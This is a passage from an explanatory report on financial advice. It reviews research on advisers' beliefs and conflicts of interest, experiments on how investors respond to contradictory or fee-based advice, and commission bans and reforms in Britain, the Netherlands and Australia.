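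Audit results also depend on what the researchers consider good advice. Anagol and colleagues describe a study for the European Commission that made 1,200 mystery-shopping visits across 27 countries and classed almost 60% of the advice as unsuitable. The study counted recommendations of shares or mutual funds as too risky. Anagol and colleagues reject that criterion because standard theory says that people should hold diversified portfolios that include shares. The Boston researchers followed the textbook view of index funds, which many advisers have never accepted.

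### Advisers who follow their own advice

*Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015) examined how advisers invested their own money to find out how many believe in the active funds they recommend. Three Canadian firms supplied records from 1999 to 2012 covering 5,920 advisers and about 581,000 clients. About 3,500 of the advisers also had personal accounts at their firms, and clients could not see these accounts.

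The advisers invested much as their clients did, and if anything slightly worse:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of portfolio in passive funds | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Average rank of funds bought, by the previous year's return (50 would mean no return-chasing) | 59 | 61 |
| Yearly turnover in retirement accounts | 29.7% | 35.7% |

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) reports that advisers' own net returns were −3% a year, similar to their clients'.

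Advisers who left the industry kept chasing returns and buying active funds, even though they no longer had clients to impress. The funds they chose were even more expensive than the average client's. This suggests that such portfolios reflect what advisers believe, although working advisers might also have other motives. Owning expensive funds lets them truthfully tell clients that they do, and they receive the commission on their own purchases, which makes these funds cheaper for them than for anyone else.

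Linnainmaa and colleagues tested whether advisers' pay or advisers' beliefs better explained clients' behaviour. Differences in how much advisers earned per dollar of client money explained only 0.4% of the variation in how strongly their clients chased returns. Adding the advisers' own return-chasing raised this to 11.2%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, but advisers' own habits predicted how clients invested much better than advisers' pay did.

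All the advisers compared worked in an industry that ran on commission, so the comparison cannot show what they would have recommended in one that did not. Commissions may also shape what advisers believe. Firms that depend on active funds have a strong incentive to hire people who believe in them and to train others to do so, and someone who thinks a handful of index funds is enough is unlikely to choose a career recommending funds. A sincere belief in active management could therefore result partly from how the industry earns its money.

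The same records contain clear evidence of conflicts of interest. Most client money was in funds that typically paid the adviser 5% at sale and 0.5% a year afterwards, and charged clients a penalty for leaving within seven years. Once the penalty expired, the adviser could move the client to a fund that paid the adviser 1% a year, or $100 instead of $50 on a $10,000 investment. Clients' sales of the original funds jumped at exactly seven years. When clients bought a replacement at that point, they bought a fund of the same type 87.6% of the time, compared with 37.5% in other months. It is hard to see what clients gained from most of these switches.

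Sincere error therefore explains part of the bad advice and self-interest another part, but the Boston figures alone don't show how much of the 85.4% each explains. The brokers' stronger bias fits self-interest, although people who believe in active funds may also be more likely to become brokers. A sincerely mistaken adviser is harder for a client to guard against, because if she asks what he does with his own money, his honest answer will reassure her.

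Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that switching from commissions to fees may do little to improve advice. They suggest telling clients what they pay and how their investments perform against reasonable passive alternatives, in the hope that clients will then seek out better advisers. This remedy depends on clients caring about the comparison.

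## Investors offered advice that contradicts them

Real investors, unlike the people who posed as clients in the audits, have their own opinions to defend. In the video experiment mentioned earlier, Schoar and her co-author Yang Sun showed about 500 people in Boston an adviser who either shared or rejected their view of investing. Most of those who heard the opposite view moved towards it. In Germany, where brokerage customers had to ask for advice themselves, very few accepted it even when it was free.

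### How participants rated unwelcome advice

The Boston experiment ran from June to November 2012, although the latest version of the paper dates from December 2025. Participants first ranked seven ingredients of an investment strategy by importance. Schoar and Sun turned four of these rankings into a score between −4 and +4. Diversification and low fees each added a point if ranked in the top three and subtracted one if ranked in the bottom three. Picking good stocks and timing the market counted in the opposite direction. Schoar and Sun classed people with a positive score as leaning towards index funds and the rest as leaning towards active funds. The survey never used either label, so participants had not openly taken a side they might feel bound to defend.

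Each participant then watched either the index-fund or the active-fund video, chosen at random. In both, an actor posing as an adviser spoke for four to six minutes. Working advisers helped with the scripts, which used real figures selectively. For example, the actor in the active-fund video mentioned that the 20 best-performing funds over a 20-year period had all been active, which does not help investors identify future top performers.

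Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average was 6.4. They agreed less with advice that contradicted their earlier view than with advice that matched it, by 0.64 points. They also agreed more with the index-fund advice than with the active advice, again by 0.64 points, so what the advice recommended mattered about as much as whether it matched their view.

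The penalty for contradiction depended heavily on financial knowledge. Participants had answered eight test questions on topics such as compound interest and diversification, and those with at least six right answers counted as knowledgeable. The penalty was 1.2 points among knowledgeable participants and 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, among everyone else. Knowledgeable participants who were unusually confident for their test score penalized contradictory advice even more.

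Most of the penalty fell on the weaker advice, so this result is less discouraging for a candid adviser with well-informed clients than it looks. The table splits the ratings by participants' beliefs and the video they watched. Each rating is the difference from the ratings given by participants in the same column who leaned towards active funds and watched the active video. The last column gives the share of all participants who chose an index fund at the end of the session.

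| Participant's earlier view | Video | Rating, knowledgeable | Rating, less knowledgeable | Chose an index fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active (agrees) | baseline | baseline | 25% |
| Active | Index (contradicts) | −0.18 | +0.06 | 81% |
| Index | Index (agrees) | +0.90 | +0.32 | 94% |
| Index | Active (contradicts) | −1.08 | −0.23 | 49% |

Knowledgeable participants who already favoured index funds rated the active video about two points below the index video. The second row is the closest to candid advice, because there someone who believes in picking stocks hears a recommendation to buy index funds. Compared with an adviser who agreed with them, this adviser scored 0.18 points lower among knowledgeable participants and trivially higher among the others. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, although the groups were small enough that a true loss of 0.9 points among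 the knowledgeable would also fit the data. These participants may not have minded the contradiction, or they may have minded it but found the case for index funds good enough to make up for it.

### Changes in belief and choice of fund

Participants ranked the seven ingredients again after the video. Among knowledgeable people who disagreed with the video they watched, the index video moved the score by 2.8 points on average and the active video by only 0.85. Among less knowledgeable people who disagreed, the shifts were 3.3 and 2.3 points. People who watched a video they agreed with changed much less.

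Participants had a reason to take the choice of fund seriously, because they could win $3,000 invested in whichever of six funds they picked, which they would receive after several months. Among people who had leaned towards active funds, 81% chose an index fund after the index video, compared with 25% after the active one. The active video had almost as large an effect in the other direction.

The experiment made advice easy to follow, however. Schoar and Sun had matched each index fund with an active fund of similar past risk and return after fees, so participants gave up little by following the advice they had just heard. They also did not have to sell favourite shares or admit a past mistake, and they chose within minutes of watching the video. The experiment cannot show how many would have rearranged their own savings a month later.

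The participants had also volunteered for a study of investment advice, were younger and better educated than the population of Boston, and heard the whole argument at a prestigious university. In ordinary life, an adviser first has to persuade clients to listen.

### Trust in the adviser

Participants found the adviser equally likable whether or not they agreed with the advice. This is encouraging, because advisers who cater to clients presumably fear that clients will resent them as well as their opinions. But the actor was a stranger on a screen, and disagreement may feel more personal when it comes from someone who has managed the family's money for ten years.

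Participants who favoured index funds agreed more strongly with advice to use index funds than with advice to invest actively, but Schoar and Sun found no clear sign that they were more willing to return to the adviser who recommended index funds with their own money. The researchers conclude that advisers are unlikely to profit from recommending index funds. One possible reason is that a client who accepts that a few index funds are enough may decide she needs no more advice.

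How the adviser earned money affected trust even though the advice was the same. In about half of the videos, the actor explained how clients paid, describing either a flat fee that did not depend on sales or a commission from fund companies. The stated cost of investing $10,000 was $300 in both versions, so price cannot explain the difference in ratings. Participants rated the flat-fee adviser about 0.55 points higher than the one on commission, a difference nearly as large as the average penalty for contradiction. They also moved about 0.7 points further towards the flat-fee adviser's recommendation.

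The less knowledgeable participants responded most strongly to the fee, perhaps because they knew that they could not judge the argument. So people who would be naive clients in Inderst and Ottaviani's models can become wary once they hear about the conflict of interest. But the conflict was explicit in the script, and the flat-fee adviser added that he or she had no financial reason to favour any product. A line in a bank's terms and conditions would probably have less effect. Participants also did not have to pay the $300, so the ratings measure trust in fee-only advice and are weak evidence of willingness to buy it.

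Trust can also depend on the order in which an adviser gives advice. In an experiment reported in *First Impressions Matter*, Agnew and colleagues (2018) varied advisers' personal characteristics, their credentials and the sequence of their advice to see whom participants came to trust. Schoar and Sun describe the experiment as one of the closest to their own.

The order in which an adviser gives advice matters because clients can check some of it for themselves. Almost anyone can see that paying off an expensive credit card is sensible, but few can tell whether a particular fund is good value. If the adviser starts with the credit card and gets it right, the client may then trust the advice about the fund, where she cannot spot a mistake. If the adviser gets the easy question wrong, she may ignore sound advice on the hard one. A candid adviser could therefore raise an unwelcome point only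 after being right about something simpler, though a dishonest adviser could build trust the same way to sell an expensive fund.

### Free advice that few investors wanted

Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues (2011), in *Good Financial Advice*, studied what happens when investors can decline advice. In 2009 one of Europe's largest brokerages offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen customers. It messaged each customer through their brokerage account and telephoned those who did not respond.

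The advice came from a portfolio optimiser, software that calculates a mix of investments that balances expected return against risk. It did not promote products with high commissions, and the service ended automatically, so customers did not have to remember to cancel it. This removed the two usual objections to financial advice, its price and the adviser's interest in a sale.

The researchers judged the advice by comparing each customer's portfolio with what it would have been if the customer had followed every recommendation. Their main measure was the share of risk that comes from particular companies or sectors, which an investor can remove by diversifying. This share was lower in the recommended portfolios, which contained many more index funds. The share of German stocks would have fallen from 52% to 31%. This method doesn't measure whether the recommended investments later did well,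 but it keeps good luck from being mistaken for sound advice.

The researchers measured whether customers followed the advice by comparing the recommendations with the trades in each account for up to ten months, so the results did not depend on what customers remembered or intended to do.

About 5% of customers, roughly 400 people, accepted the offer. They were more likely than the rest to be male, older, wealthier, financially sophisticated and long-standing customers of the brokerage. Customers with the worst past performance were less likely to accept, although they had the most to gain. Most of those who accepted followed none of the recommendations. More than a third acted against them, buying securities that the optimiser had not recommended and selling ones that it had recommended keeping.

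On these figures, fewer than 200 of the 8,000 customers followed any of the advice. Those who followed it improved their portfolios. Bhattacharya and colleagues calculate that customers who accepted the offer of advice but then ignored it would have gained even more by following it.

The study is strong evidence against the idea that investors would take up good advice in large numbers if it were free of conflicts of interest. It is weaker evidence about investors in general, because people who open a brokerage account have usually decided to choose their own investments, and many of those who wanted an adviser had probably gone elsewhere.

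### The same advice for a flat fee

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Switching from commissions on mutual funds to flat-fees* (Meyer, Uhr and colleagues, 2023), followed customers of a German online bank from 2008 to 2015. Under the bank's usual scheme, customers paid an entry charge averaging 2% of the purchase when they bought a fund, and the bank also received commission from the fund company. From September 2009, customers could instead pay between 0.7% and 1% of their whole portfolio each year, and the bank would drop the entry charges and refund the commissions.

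Everything else about the service stayed the same. The bank routed customers' phone calls at random to salaried advisers, who all worked from one list of recommended funds. Calling cost nothing extra under either scheme, so the offer tested whether customers wanted a visible fee in place of commission, not whether they would pay for advice.

Few did, as the table shows. The percentages for advised customers come from an earlier version of the paper.

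| Customers | Number | Adopted the flat fee | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 55,551 | 1,034 | 1.9% |
| Already using the bank's advice | 8,527 | 699 | 8.2% |
| Began using advice after the flat fee appeared | 1,715 | 335 | 19.5% |

That earlier version, *Same bank, same clients but different pricing* by Meyer, Loos and colleagues, reported adoption of 1.26%. That figure matches a count of only the 699 customers who already used advice, excluding the 335 who were new to it.

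Many customers had a good reason to refuse. For someone with a typical portfolio of €60,000, half of it in funds, the flat fee would cost €600 a year, because it also applied to her shares and bonds. If the fund companies paid the bank 0.5% of her fund holdings a year, she would get €150 back. She would have to buy €22,500 of funds every year, three quarters of what she held in funds, to save the remaining €450 in entry charges. The bank designed the fee to be cheaper for about half of its customers, mainly those who held a lot of funds and traded them often.

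Only 23.8% of new users of advice who would clearly have saved money with the flat fee chose it, so cost was not the only obstacle. It was slightly harder for these customers than for existing ones to end up in the commission scheme through inaction, because they had to confirm which scheme they wanted.

Meyer and colleagues matched the 699 customers who already used advice before switching with similar customers who stayed on commission. Both groups had spoken to an adviser about once a year. After switching, the first group did so about 3.5 times a year, and the difference between the groups lasted for the three years that the researchers tracked.

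Switchers also became much more likely to do what the adviser suggested. They followed 15% of recommendations to buy shares or share funds before the switch and 65% afterwards, while the matched customers stayed at around 30%. The change was just as large for recommendations to sell, from 31% to 81%. Selling had always been free, so lower charges cannot easily explain that rise. Of the advice in these records, a recommendation to sell also comes closest to openly contradicting the client, because the adviser is telling her to get rid of something she chose to own.

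The most likely explanation is that customers trusted the same advice more once the commission was removed. In a survey of 45 flat-fee customers, 54% said the adviser now worked in their interest and 49% thought the advice had improved, although it had not changed. The sample is too small to prove much, but the answers fit the higher ratings the Boston participants gave a flat-fee adviser.

Switching was voluntary, however, so customers may have chosen the flat fee because they already planned to buy more funds and rely more on advice. Meyer and colleagues found similar results on trading and use of advice among customers who switched in the month the bank e-mailed them about the offer. Those customers are less likely to have timed the switch around their own plans, but they still chose to switch. Even after matching, the comparison group had previously followed twice as many recommendations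 to buy shares as the switchers, a large gap in the behaviour that matters most here. Part of that gap may come from incomplete records, because before 2010 advisers did not have to note whether they were recommending a purchase or a sale.

The advice was not especially candid either. The list consisted mainly of active funds, which had higher entry charges than funds not on the list. Switchers raised the share of active funds in their portfolios by 18 percentage points. They became better diversified, and their returns before entry charges improved relative to the matched customers, but a textbook adviser would have recommended something cheaper to many of them. Removing the commission made clients more willing to follow advice, presumably whether the advice was good or mediocre.

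At a second German bank, where customers met advisers in branches, those who moved to a flat fee in 2013 or 2014 also spread their money more widely. But they received extra newsletters and analysts' reports too, so the fee may not have caused the change.

### Why investors turn advice down

The 95% who refused free advice had not yet heard it, so they cannot have refused it because it contradicted them. Some may have guessed that it would criticise their portfolios, but the ordinary reasons for ignoring a message from a brokerage deserve at least as much weight.

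**Inattention and inertia.** Customers may never have opened the e-mail. The telephone calls should have reached many of them, and accepting took little effort by then, yet still only about 5% accepted. Inertia probably explains more at the bank with the flat fee, where existing users of advice had to act to leave the commission scheme. New users adopted the fee more than twice as often, but they differed from existing customers in other ways, and four in five new users still preferred commission.

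Distrust may explain some of the refusals. The free offer was time-limited and came from a company that earns money on trades, so it looked like a sales promotion. Customers could not verify that the optimiser was unbiased, and they could reasonably have wondered how the brokerage benefited. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that greater trust might have led more people to follow the advice. The behaviour of the German switchers and the Boston comparison of flat fees and commissions support this, but neither study measured why people refused the free offer.

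**Satisfaction with one's own choices.** At the bank that Meyer and colleagues studied, fewer than one in five customers in the sample ever called the free advisers. Most of the others may have enjoyed investing or thought they were doing well enough. Acceptance was low among customers with the worst returns, but they too may have thought they were doing well enough, because people often have only a vague idea of how their portfolio compares with the market.

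Contradiction is a more plausible obstacle once people have agreed to receive the advice. They had asked for it and presumably read some of it, so inattention is a weaker explanation. Following the advice in full meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio, which was close to a rejection of everything they had done, and also a lot of work. The customers were already turning over 70% of their portfolios each year, which suggests that they did not mind trading, although buying one promising share is easier than carrying out a long list of somebody else's instructions.

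The third or more who acted against the advice may not have rejected it deliberately, because people who trade that much will buy unrecommended shares simply by carrying on as before. Their trades show that the advice did not change their habits, but not whether they disagreed with it, distrusted it or forgot about it.

The Boston results make outright dislike of contradiction a less convincing explanation for most of this. When people heard a full argument and could act on it with one choice, the great majority of those who had favoured active funds picked an index fund. The German customers had to volunteer for the advice and then dismantle portfolios they had built themselves. Bhattacharya and colleagues propose making recommendations easier to carry out. A brokerage could test this by offering half of its advised customers a single button that makes all the trades. If few of them pressed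 it, distrust or disagreement would be a more likely reason than effort for not following the advice.

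## The British commission ban and the advice gap

When the German online bank offered a flat fee, most of its customers kept paying commission. British investors lost that option at the end of 2012, when the Retail Distribution Review (RDR) came fully into force. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, had designed the reforms. They required anyone who wanted advice on a new investment to agree a price with the adviser.

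Many people in Britain go without financial advice that would probably help them, because it is too expensive or hard to get, or because they distrust advisers or aren't interested. The financial industry often blames this "advice gap" on the Retail Distribution Review (RDR). If clients left because they could finally see the price, they probably did not value the advice much. The gap is weaker evidence of what clients want if advisers dropped them for having too little money.

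### What the reforms changed

Besides banning commission, the RDR raised the qualifications advisers needed and tightened standards for the quality and transparency of advice, according to Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap*. Advisers who called themselves independent had to consider products from across the market, and the rest had to describe their advice as restricted.

Advisers could still charge a percentage of a client's assets or make their fee depend on a sale. An adviser paid only on a sale earns nothing by telling a client to leave her money where it is. In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025) of about 18,000 adults, 20% of those who had taken advice in the past year said they had paid nothing, because payment depended on taking out a product and they had not.

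It is unclear whether advised clients pay less than before the ban. According to figures from Candid Money and Thomas, the total yearly charge has risen from about 1.5% to 1.9%, with most of the increase going to the adviser. But the typical initial charge has fallen, and the comparison is rough because the figures cover different products and clients.

### Why small pots do not pay

The typical advised client pays £2,000 a year on £250,000, or 0.8%. In the FCA's survey of advice firms, a typical adviser has 150 clients and so brings in about £300,000 a year. That money also pays for support staff, as the firms that responded employed almost one for every adviser.

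At the same rate, a client with £20,000 pays £160 a year, enough for about 47 minutes of an adviser's time at the average hourly fee of £205. An adviser would need 1,875 such clients to bring in £300,000 a year. An annual fee of £2,000 would take a tenth of each client's savings every year.

Much of an adviser's work is the same however much money the client has to invest. The adviser has to ask about the client's income, debts, family and tolerance for losses, write down the reasons for the recommendation, and accept liability if it proves unsuitable.

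Small pots were also unattractive under commission. The table applies the old standard terms and today's average fees to two clients over five years, ignoring growth.

| Client's savings | Adviser's income on the old commissions (3%, then 0.5% a year) | Adviser's income on average fees (2.4%, then 0.8% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | £1,100 | £1,280 |
| £250,000 | £13,750 | £16,000 |

At these rates, an adviser earns slightly more from a small client now than before the ban. If the RDR made small clients less worthwhile, it must be because it raised the cost of serving them or because they refused to pay a fee they could see.

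### Why people go without advice

In the year to May 2024, 8.6% of British adults, or 4.6 million people, took regulated financial advice on investments, pensions or retirement. About twice as many, 17%, recalled using a government-backed service such as Citizens Advice or MoneyHelper. These free services offer guidance, meaning information that helps people choose without recommending a particular product.

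Estimates of the advice gap vary because they count different people. The FCA has estimated that the markets for advice and guidance serve about 23 million people poorly. In its consumer survey, 15.8 million people had taken no advice in the past year but might need support, because they had at least £10,000 to invest or a pension of that size they planned to use within two years. The FCA also often mentions seven million people with £10,000 or more in cash who could be missing out on investment returns. Some of them have good reason to hold cash. Among people with at least £5,000 in savings, a quarter expected to withdraw a third or more of their savings within three years.

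The survey asked a sample of the 15.8 million why they had not used an adviser, and they could give several reasons:

| Reason | Share giving it |
|---|---|
| No need, or able to decide alone | 60% |
| Had not thought about it or got around to it | 22% |
| Could get support elsewhere | 22% |
| Trouble finding or knowing how to choose an adviser | 16% |
| Fees | 14% |
| Lack of trust or confidence in advisers | 13% |

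People were more than four times as likely to say they did not need advice as to mention fees. Only 1% said they could not find an adviser willing or able to help, although people who never looked for one could not have been turned away.

Wealthy people's behaviour also suggests that price is not the main obstacle. Among adults with £250,000 or more to invest, 66% had taken no advice in the past year, even though advisers are eager to serve them and most can afford the fee. The share was 94% among those with £10,000 to £20,000 and fell steadily as wealth rose, which is consistent with fees being large relative to small investments.

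But people who say they need no advice may be wrong. Someone who has kept £50,000 in a savings account for twenty years may never have worked out what that cost her. Only 37% of the unadvised said they had a good understanding of what advice costs, and people who have never asked the price are unlikely to give it as their reason for going without advice.

A survey by the accountancy firm KPMG, reported in LBC's *‘Game changing’ support set to help millions navigate their financial lives*, found more concern about money than the FCA's did. Among people who had never sought professional advice, 31% thought they had too little money to make it worthwhile and 26% said they couldn't afford it. The FCA's question was limited to people with at least £10,000 and KPMG's was not, which may explain much of the difference.

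In the FCA's unadvised group, 68% agreed that they would pay for advice if the cost were reasonable. The FCA then asked them to imagine investing an unexpected inheritance of £100,000 and to say how they would respond to specific prices for advice.

| Option | Price | Would definitely consider it | Would definitely or probably consider it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off advice from a local adviser | £1,500 | 9% | 36% |
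| Ongoing advice from a local adviser | £1,500, then £750 a year | 3% | 20% |
| Automated advice | £500 a year | 3% | 19% |
| Guidance from a website | Free | 28% | 76% |
| Deciding alone | Free | 22% | 63% |

The advisers' prices are lower than the real averages, yet about two thirds of respondents would probably or definitely not consider even the one-off fee. Price clearly matters to some of them. But the survey also asked, without naming a price, what kind of help they would want with investing a £100,000 inheritance. In response, 33% chose an expert who charged for a recommendation, down from 41% in 2020, and 47% preferred impartial information to make their own choice.

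Guidance also cannot contradict someone as directly as advice can. A website can explain why it is risky to put everything into one company, but it cannot tell a reader that she has done so. Some people may prefer guidance partly for this reason, though the survey had no question about this.

### Whether the ban caused the gap

The usual explanation, as Mondaq describes it, is that the RDR raised the cost of compliance, so firms concentrated on wealthier clients who could justify the fees. This is plausible because a fixed cost per client matters most when the client brings in little revenue. But if it is right, the new standards are at least as responsible as the ban on commission. Both took effect on the same day, so even a sharp fall in advice in 2013 would not show which caused it.

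Several large banks also closed or cut back their branch advice around this time, some of them after expensive misselling cases. Branches had been an obvious place for people with modest savings to meet an adviser. By 2024, only 0.6% of adults had taken advice from a bank or building society in the past year. Losing commission gave banks less reason to employ advisers, but fear of further compensation claims would also have discouraged them.

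The boundary between guidance and advice also discouraged firms, and this obstacle would exist even if commission were still legal. A bank might have wanted to suggest that a customer with £30,000 in her current account invest some of it. If the suggestion counted as a personal recommendation, the bank would have had to meet the full requirements for regulated advice. Mondaq notes that many firms became reluctant to offer tailored help.

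The share of adults taking advice rose from 6.2% in 2017 to 8.6% in 2024. The number of advice firms fell by 15% between 2021 and 2025, but the number of advisers held steady at about 31,000 as larger firms bought smaller ones. These trends do not suggest that fee-based advice is in steady decline. However, the FCA's consumer survey began four years after the ban, so it cannot show how many people lost access to advice in 2013.

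To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many people with £20,000 received advice before the reforms, how good that advice was, and what became of those people. In Inderst and Ottaviani's models, naive clients can lose more from "free" advice than from having no adviser. A saver who stopped meeting a commission-paid salesman and left her money in the bank may have gained or lost, depending on what he would have sold her.

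In 2024, after the ban, 39% of the unadvised group still disagreed that advisers were unbiased, and only 24% agreed. But trust was improving, as the share who disagreed that advisers acted in their clients' best interests fell from 34% in 2017 to 24% in 2024.

### What clients get for an ongoing fee

Only one in five people without advice would consider ongoing advice at the survey's price, but about 90% of advice firms' clients have ongoing arrangements. Perhaps the people who become clients are those who value ongoing advice. Many clients might also choose a single session if advisers offered it as readily.

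Ongoing advice has generally had to include a review, at least once a year, of whether the client's investments still suit her. According to the FCA, firms reported checking about 30% of files for initial advice but only 20% for ongoing advice, and 19% of small firms did not check any ongoing advice. Many firms would therefore be slow to notice poor ongoing advice, though these figures don't show that the advice was poor.

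Several of the FCA's consumer findings cast doubt on whether ongoing fees are an informed purchase:

- Among clients who paid a fee, 85% paid it through deductions from their investments and 12% paid the adviser directly.
- 67% of advised adults said that they had most recently taken advice because their adviser contacted them for an annual review.
- Among those who had been with their adviser for about three years or less, 35% had compared two or more advisers before choosing. Of these, 59% had looked at fees, so only about one in five newer clients had compared prices.

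Other answers are more favourable. Two thirds of advised adults said they understood what advice costs, and 68% of those who paid a fee considered it good value or about right. But clients can't easily judge value without knowing the alternatives. In a related sample of 274 people who used wealth managers (firms that invest on a client's behalf), 41% were unsure whether performance justified the fees or had not compared that performance with options such as index funds.

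A percentage fee also rises without a new decision by the client. If her £250,000 grows to £375,000, her annual fee goes from £2,000 to £3,000 even if the review takes no longer. A better test of demand would be to send some clients an annual bill to approve and keep deducting the fee from others. If far fewer of the first group renewed, inertia would explain much of the apparent demand.

The FCA is instead giving firms more freedom over what they provide. Under rules published in December 2026, periodic reviews will replace the required annual review, according to COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026). The regulator hopes this will encourage other ways of charging, such as subscriptions. Firms could also provide fewer reviews for the same percentage fee, and clients who rarely look at the fee might not object.

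### Targeted support

Since 6 April 2026, firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer targeted support, a service between guidance and full advice. The firm defines a group of customers with a common need and similar circumstances, and makes a ready-made suggestion to everyone in the group. The firm does not have to assess each customer's finances in full. For example, a pension provider might suggest a higher contribution to customers of a certain age who are saving too little.

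Any authorised firm may charge for targeted support if it can show the price is fair value, according to A&O Shearman's *Cheat Sheet—FCA's New Targeted Support Regime* (2026), a law firm's guide to the near-final rules. FCA-regulated firms also need at least £500,000 of capital, which will keep out many small advice firms. A large provider could easily offer the service free and recover the cost from products that customers later buy. Customers would again receive advice without seeing a price, although the provider would earn from its own products rather than pay commission to an outside adviser.

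Firms were slow to apply for targeted support authorisation at first. Seven had applied by late March and 13 by July (Professional Adviser, *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation*, 2026). The first seven to receive permission were Royal London, Vanguard, Quilter, Legal & General, Aviva and the digital banks Monzo and Zopa. Barclays followed in September and planned to start with new investors (Professional Adviser, *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation*, 2026). By December, 19 firms had permission (LBC, *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’*).

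These numbers are for firms, and the evidence for forecasts of customer demand is weaker. The FCA expects that firms could offer extra help to at least 18 million people over ten years. In KPMG's survey, 44% of people were confident they would use targeted support. But at the German brokerage that offered free advice, only 5% of customers accepted it, and fewer than half of those followed any of it. At the same rates, 900,000 of the 18 million would accept the help and fewer than 450,000 would follow any of it.

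Targeted support may do better than this because firms can build it into decisions that customers are already making. The investment platform AJ Bell offers it to people choosing an investment while opening a pension (Professional Adviser, *AJ Bell launches targeted support through its low-cost pension*, 2026). Legal & General has included it in a product for drawing a retirement income (Professional Pensions, *L&G launches retirement solution with embedded targeted support*, 2026). These customers don't have to seek out an adviser or dismantle a portfolio they built themselves.

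For the same reason, high uptake would be weak evidence of demand for candour. A customer opening a pension will probably welcome help choosing an investment. The suggestion is less likely to contradict her, and following it usually earns the provider money. A stronger test would be whether providers suggest repaying a mortgage or moving to a cheaper rival, and whether customers follow those suggestions. One advantage of standard suggestions is that a firm making the same suggestion to everyone in a group cannot easily adjust it to flatter each person's opinions.

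From 2 June 2027, new rules will also make it easier for advisers to give personal advice on a single question, such as how to invest a lump sum, without reviewing all of the client's finances. The FCA estimates that more than 200,000 people could gain access to this "limited scope" advice or to cheaper tiers of ongoing advice, little more than 1% of the 15.8 million who might need support. Rachel Vahey of AJ Bell, quoted in Investment International's *FCA unveils limited scope advice reforms*, doubts that less paperwork will make unprofitable clients worth serving, because advisers will still be liable if something goes wrong. A 2.4% fee for initial advice on £20,000 is £480, which covers less than two and a half hours of work at £205 an hour.

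## Commission bans and caps in the Netherlands, Australia, India and Israel

Britain banned commission on the same day that it introduced tougher standards for advisers, so it is hard to tell what the ban did by itself. Four other countries began restricting commissions between 2009 and 2013. The Netherlands and Australia made clients pay for investment advice directly, as Britain did. India banned one kind of charge but not others. Israel only reduced commissions, but by very different amounts for different funds, which makes its reform the easiest to evaluate.

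| Country | What the rules restricted | When | What they still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Commission on complex insurance and mortgages, then on investments | 2013 and 2014 | Commission on non-life insurance |
| Australia | Commission on new investments sold with advice | 2013, extended to older sales in 2021 | Capped commission on life insurance |
| India | Entry charges on mutual funds, then upfront commission | 2009, 2015 and 2018 | Trail commission |
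| Israel | The yearly commission that funds pay to banks | May 2013 | Commission at lower rates |

### The Netherlands

The Dutch ban followed a misselling scandal over insurance policies that doubled as investments. According to van Beusekom of the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, the government had first tried milder measures, such as greater transparency, but these did not work.

The Dutch ban of 2013 covered complex products such as life insurance and mortgages (Sebastian, Noth and Grafe, 2023, *The Effect of Commission Bans on Household Wealth*). From January 2014, clients also had to pay directly for investment advice, portfolio management and execution-only services, in which a firm carries out orders without giving advice. The investment ban protected only non-professional investors, according to Mondaq. Sellers of non-life insurance could still earn commission, but not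 bonuses for sales volume. The rules do not prescribe a fee structure, so advisers can still charge a percentage of assets.

The Dutch government evaluated the ban in 2017 and concluded that it worked well for complex products, according to the government's official publications (Officiële bekendmakingen). It saw no reason to extend the ban to non-life insurance. The evaluation drew on two studies. *Zakelijker verhoudingen* (Risseeuw, Hoefsloot and colleagues, 2017) covered the market. The other study covered consumers' choices and described a concern that people who see the price of advice may overestimate their own knowledge and go without advice.

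Before the ban, execution-only customers paid the same 0.75% to 1% of their assets each year as advised clients, according to the AFM. A customer with €50,000 therefore paid €375 to €500 a year for distribution, with or without advice. The AFM also reported that some fund companies had since cut their prices by roughly half, especially for index funds.

The Dutch ban probably explains only part of the improvement. Fitzpatrick (2023), in *Does UK RDR show the EU must ban fund retrocessions?*, cites a trade body's finding that average charges on European share funds fell from 1.49% to 1.21% between 2013 and 2021, although most of the EU had no ban. Heuvelman, also of the AFM, says advice improved because of both the ban and other investor protection rules. The AFM is not neutral, since it enforces the ban and has argued for extending it across Europe.

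What clients did once they could see the price of advice is less clear. Sebastian and colleagues cite research by Jong, who found no unusual fall in the number of independent Dutch advisers but found that consumers tended to choose the cheapest advice over the best. The investor lobby group BETTER FINANCE claims in its *Evidence Paper on Detrimental Effects of Inducements* (2022) that the official evaluations found no advice gap in either the Netherlands or Britain.

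According to the AFM, some firms offered a €600 discount to customers who organised their own financial paperwork online. The AFM's impression was that about a quarter of customers took discounts of this kind and saved €30 million a year in total, which at €600 each would be about 50,000 people. These customers did the clerical work themselves but still paid for the adviser's judgment. Firms had no incentive to offer them that choice under commission.

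Some firms kept making banned payments. The AFM fined the broker BUX €1.6 million for paying existing customers, comparison websites and social media influencers to bring in new customers, according to FX News Group's *BUX fined €1.6M for referral fees violating the inducements ban*. BUX said the payments had never come at its customers' expense.

### Australia

Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms, compulsory from July 2013, banned commission on new investments sold with advice and required advisers to act in the client's best interests. But advisers could keep collecting commission on investments they had already sold. This gave them a reason to leave clients in old products, since moving a client to a cheaper one could end the payments.

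A royal commission led by the judge Kenneth Hayne exposed widespread misconduct in the industry, including charging clients for services they never received. His final report in 2019 recommended ending the older commissions, and they stopped at the start of 2021. Parliament had capped commission on life insurance instead of banning it. Sebastian and colleagues note that in July 2020 the government also banned commission on sales of listed investment companies, which are funds traded on the stock exchange.

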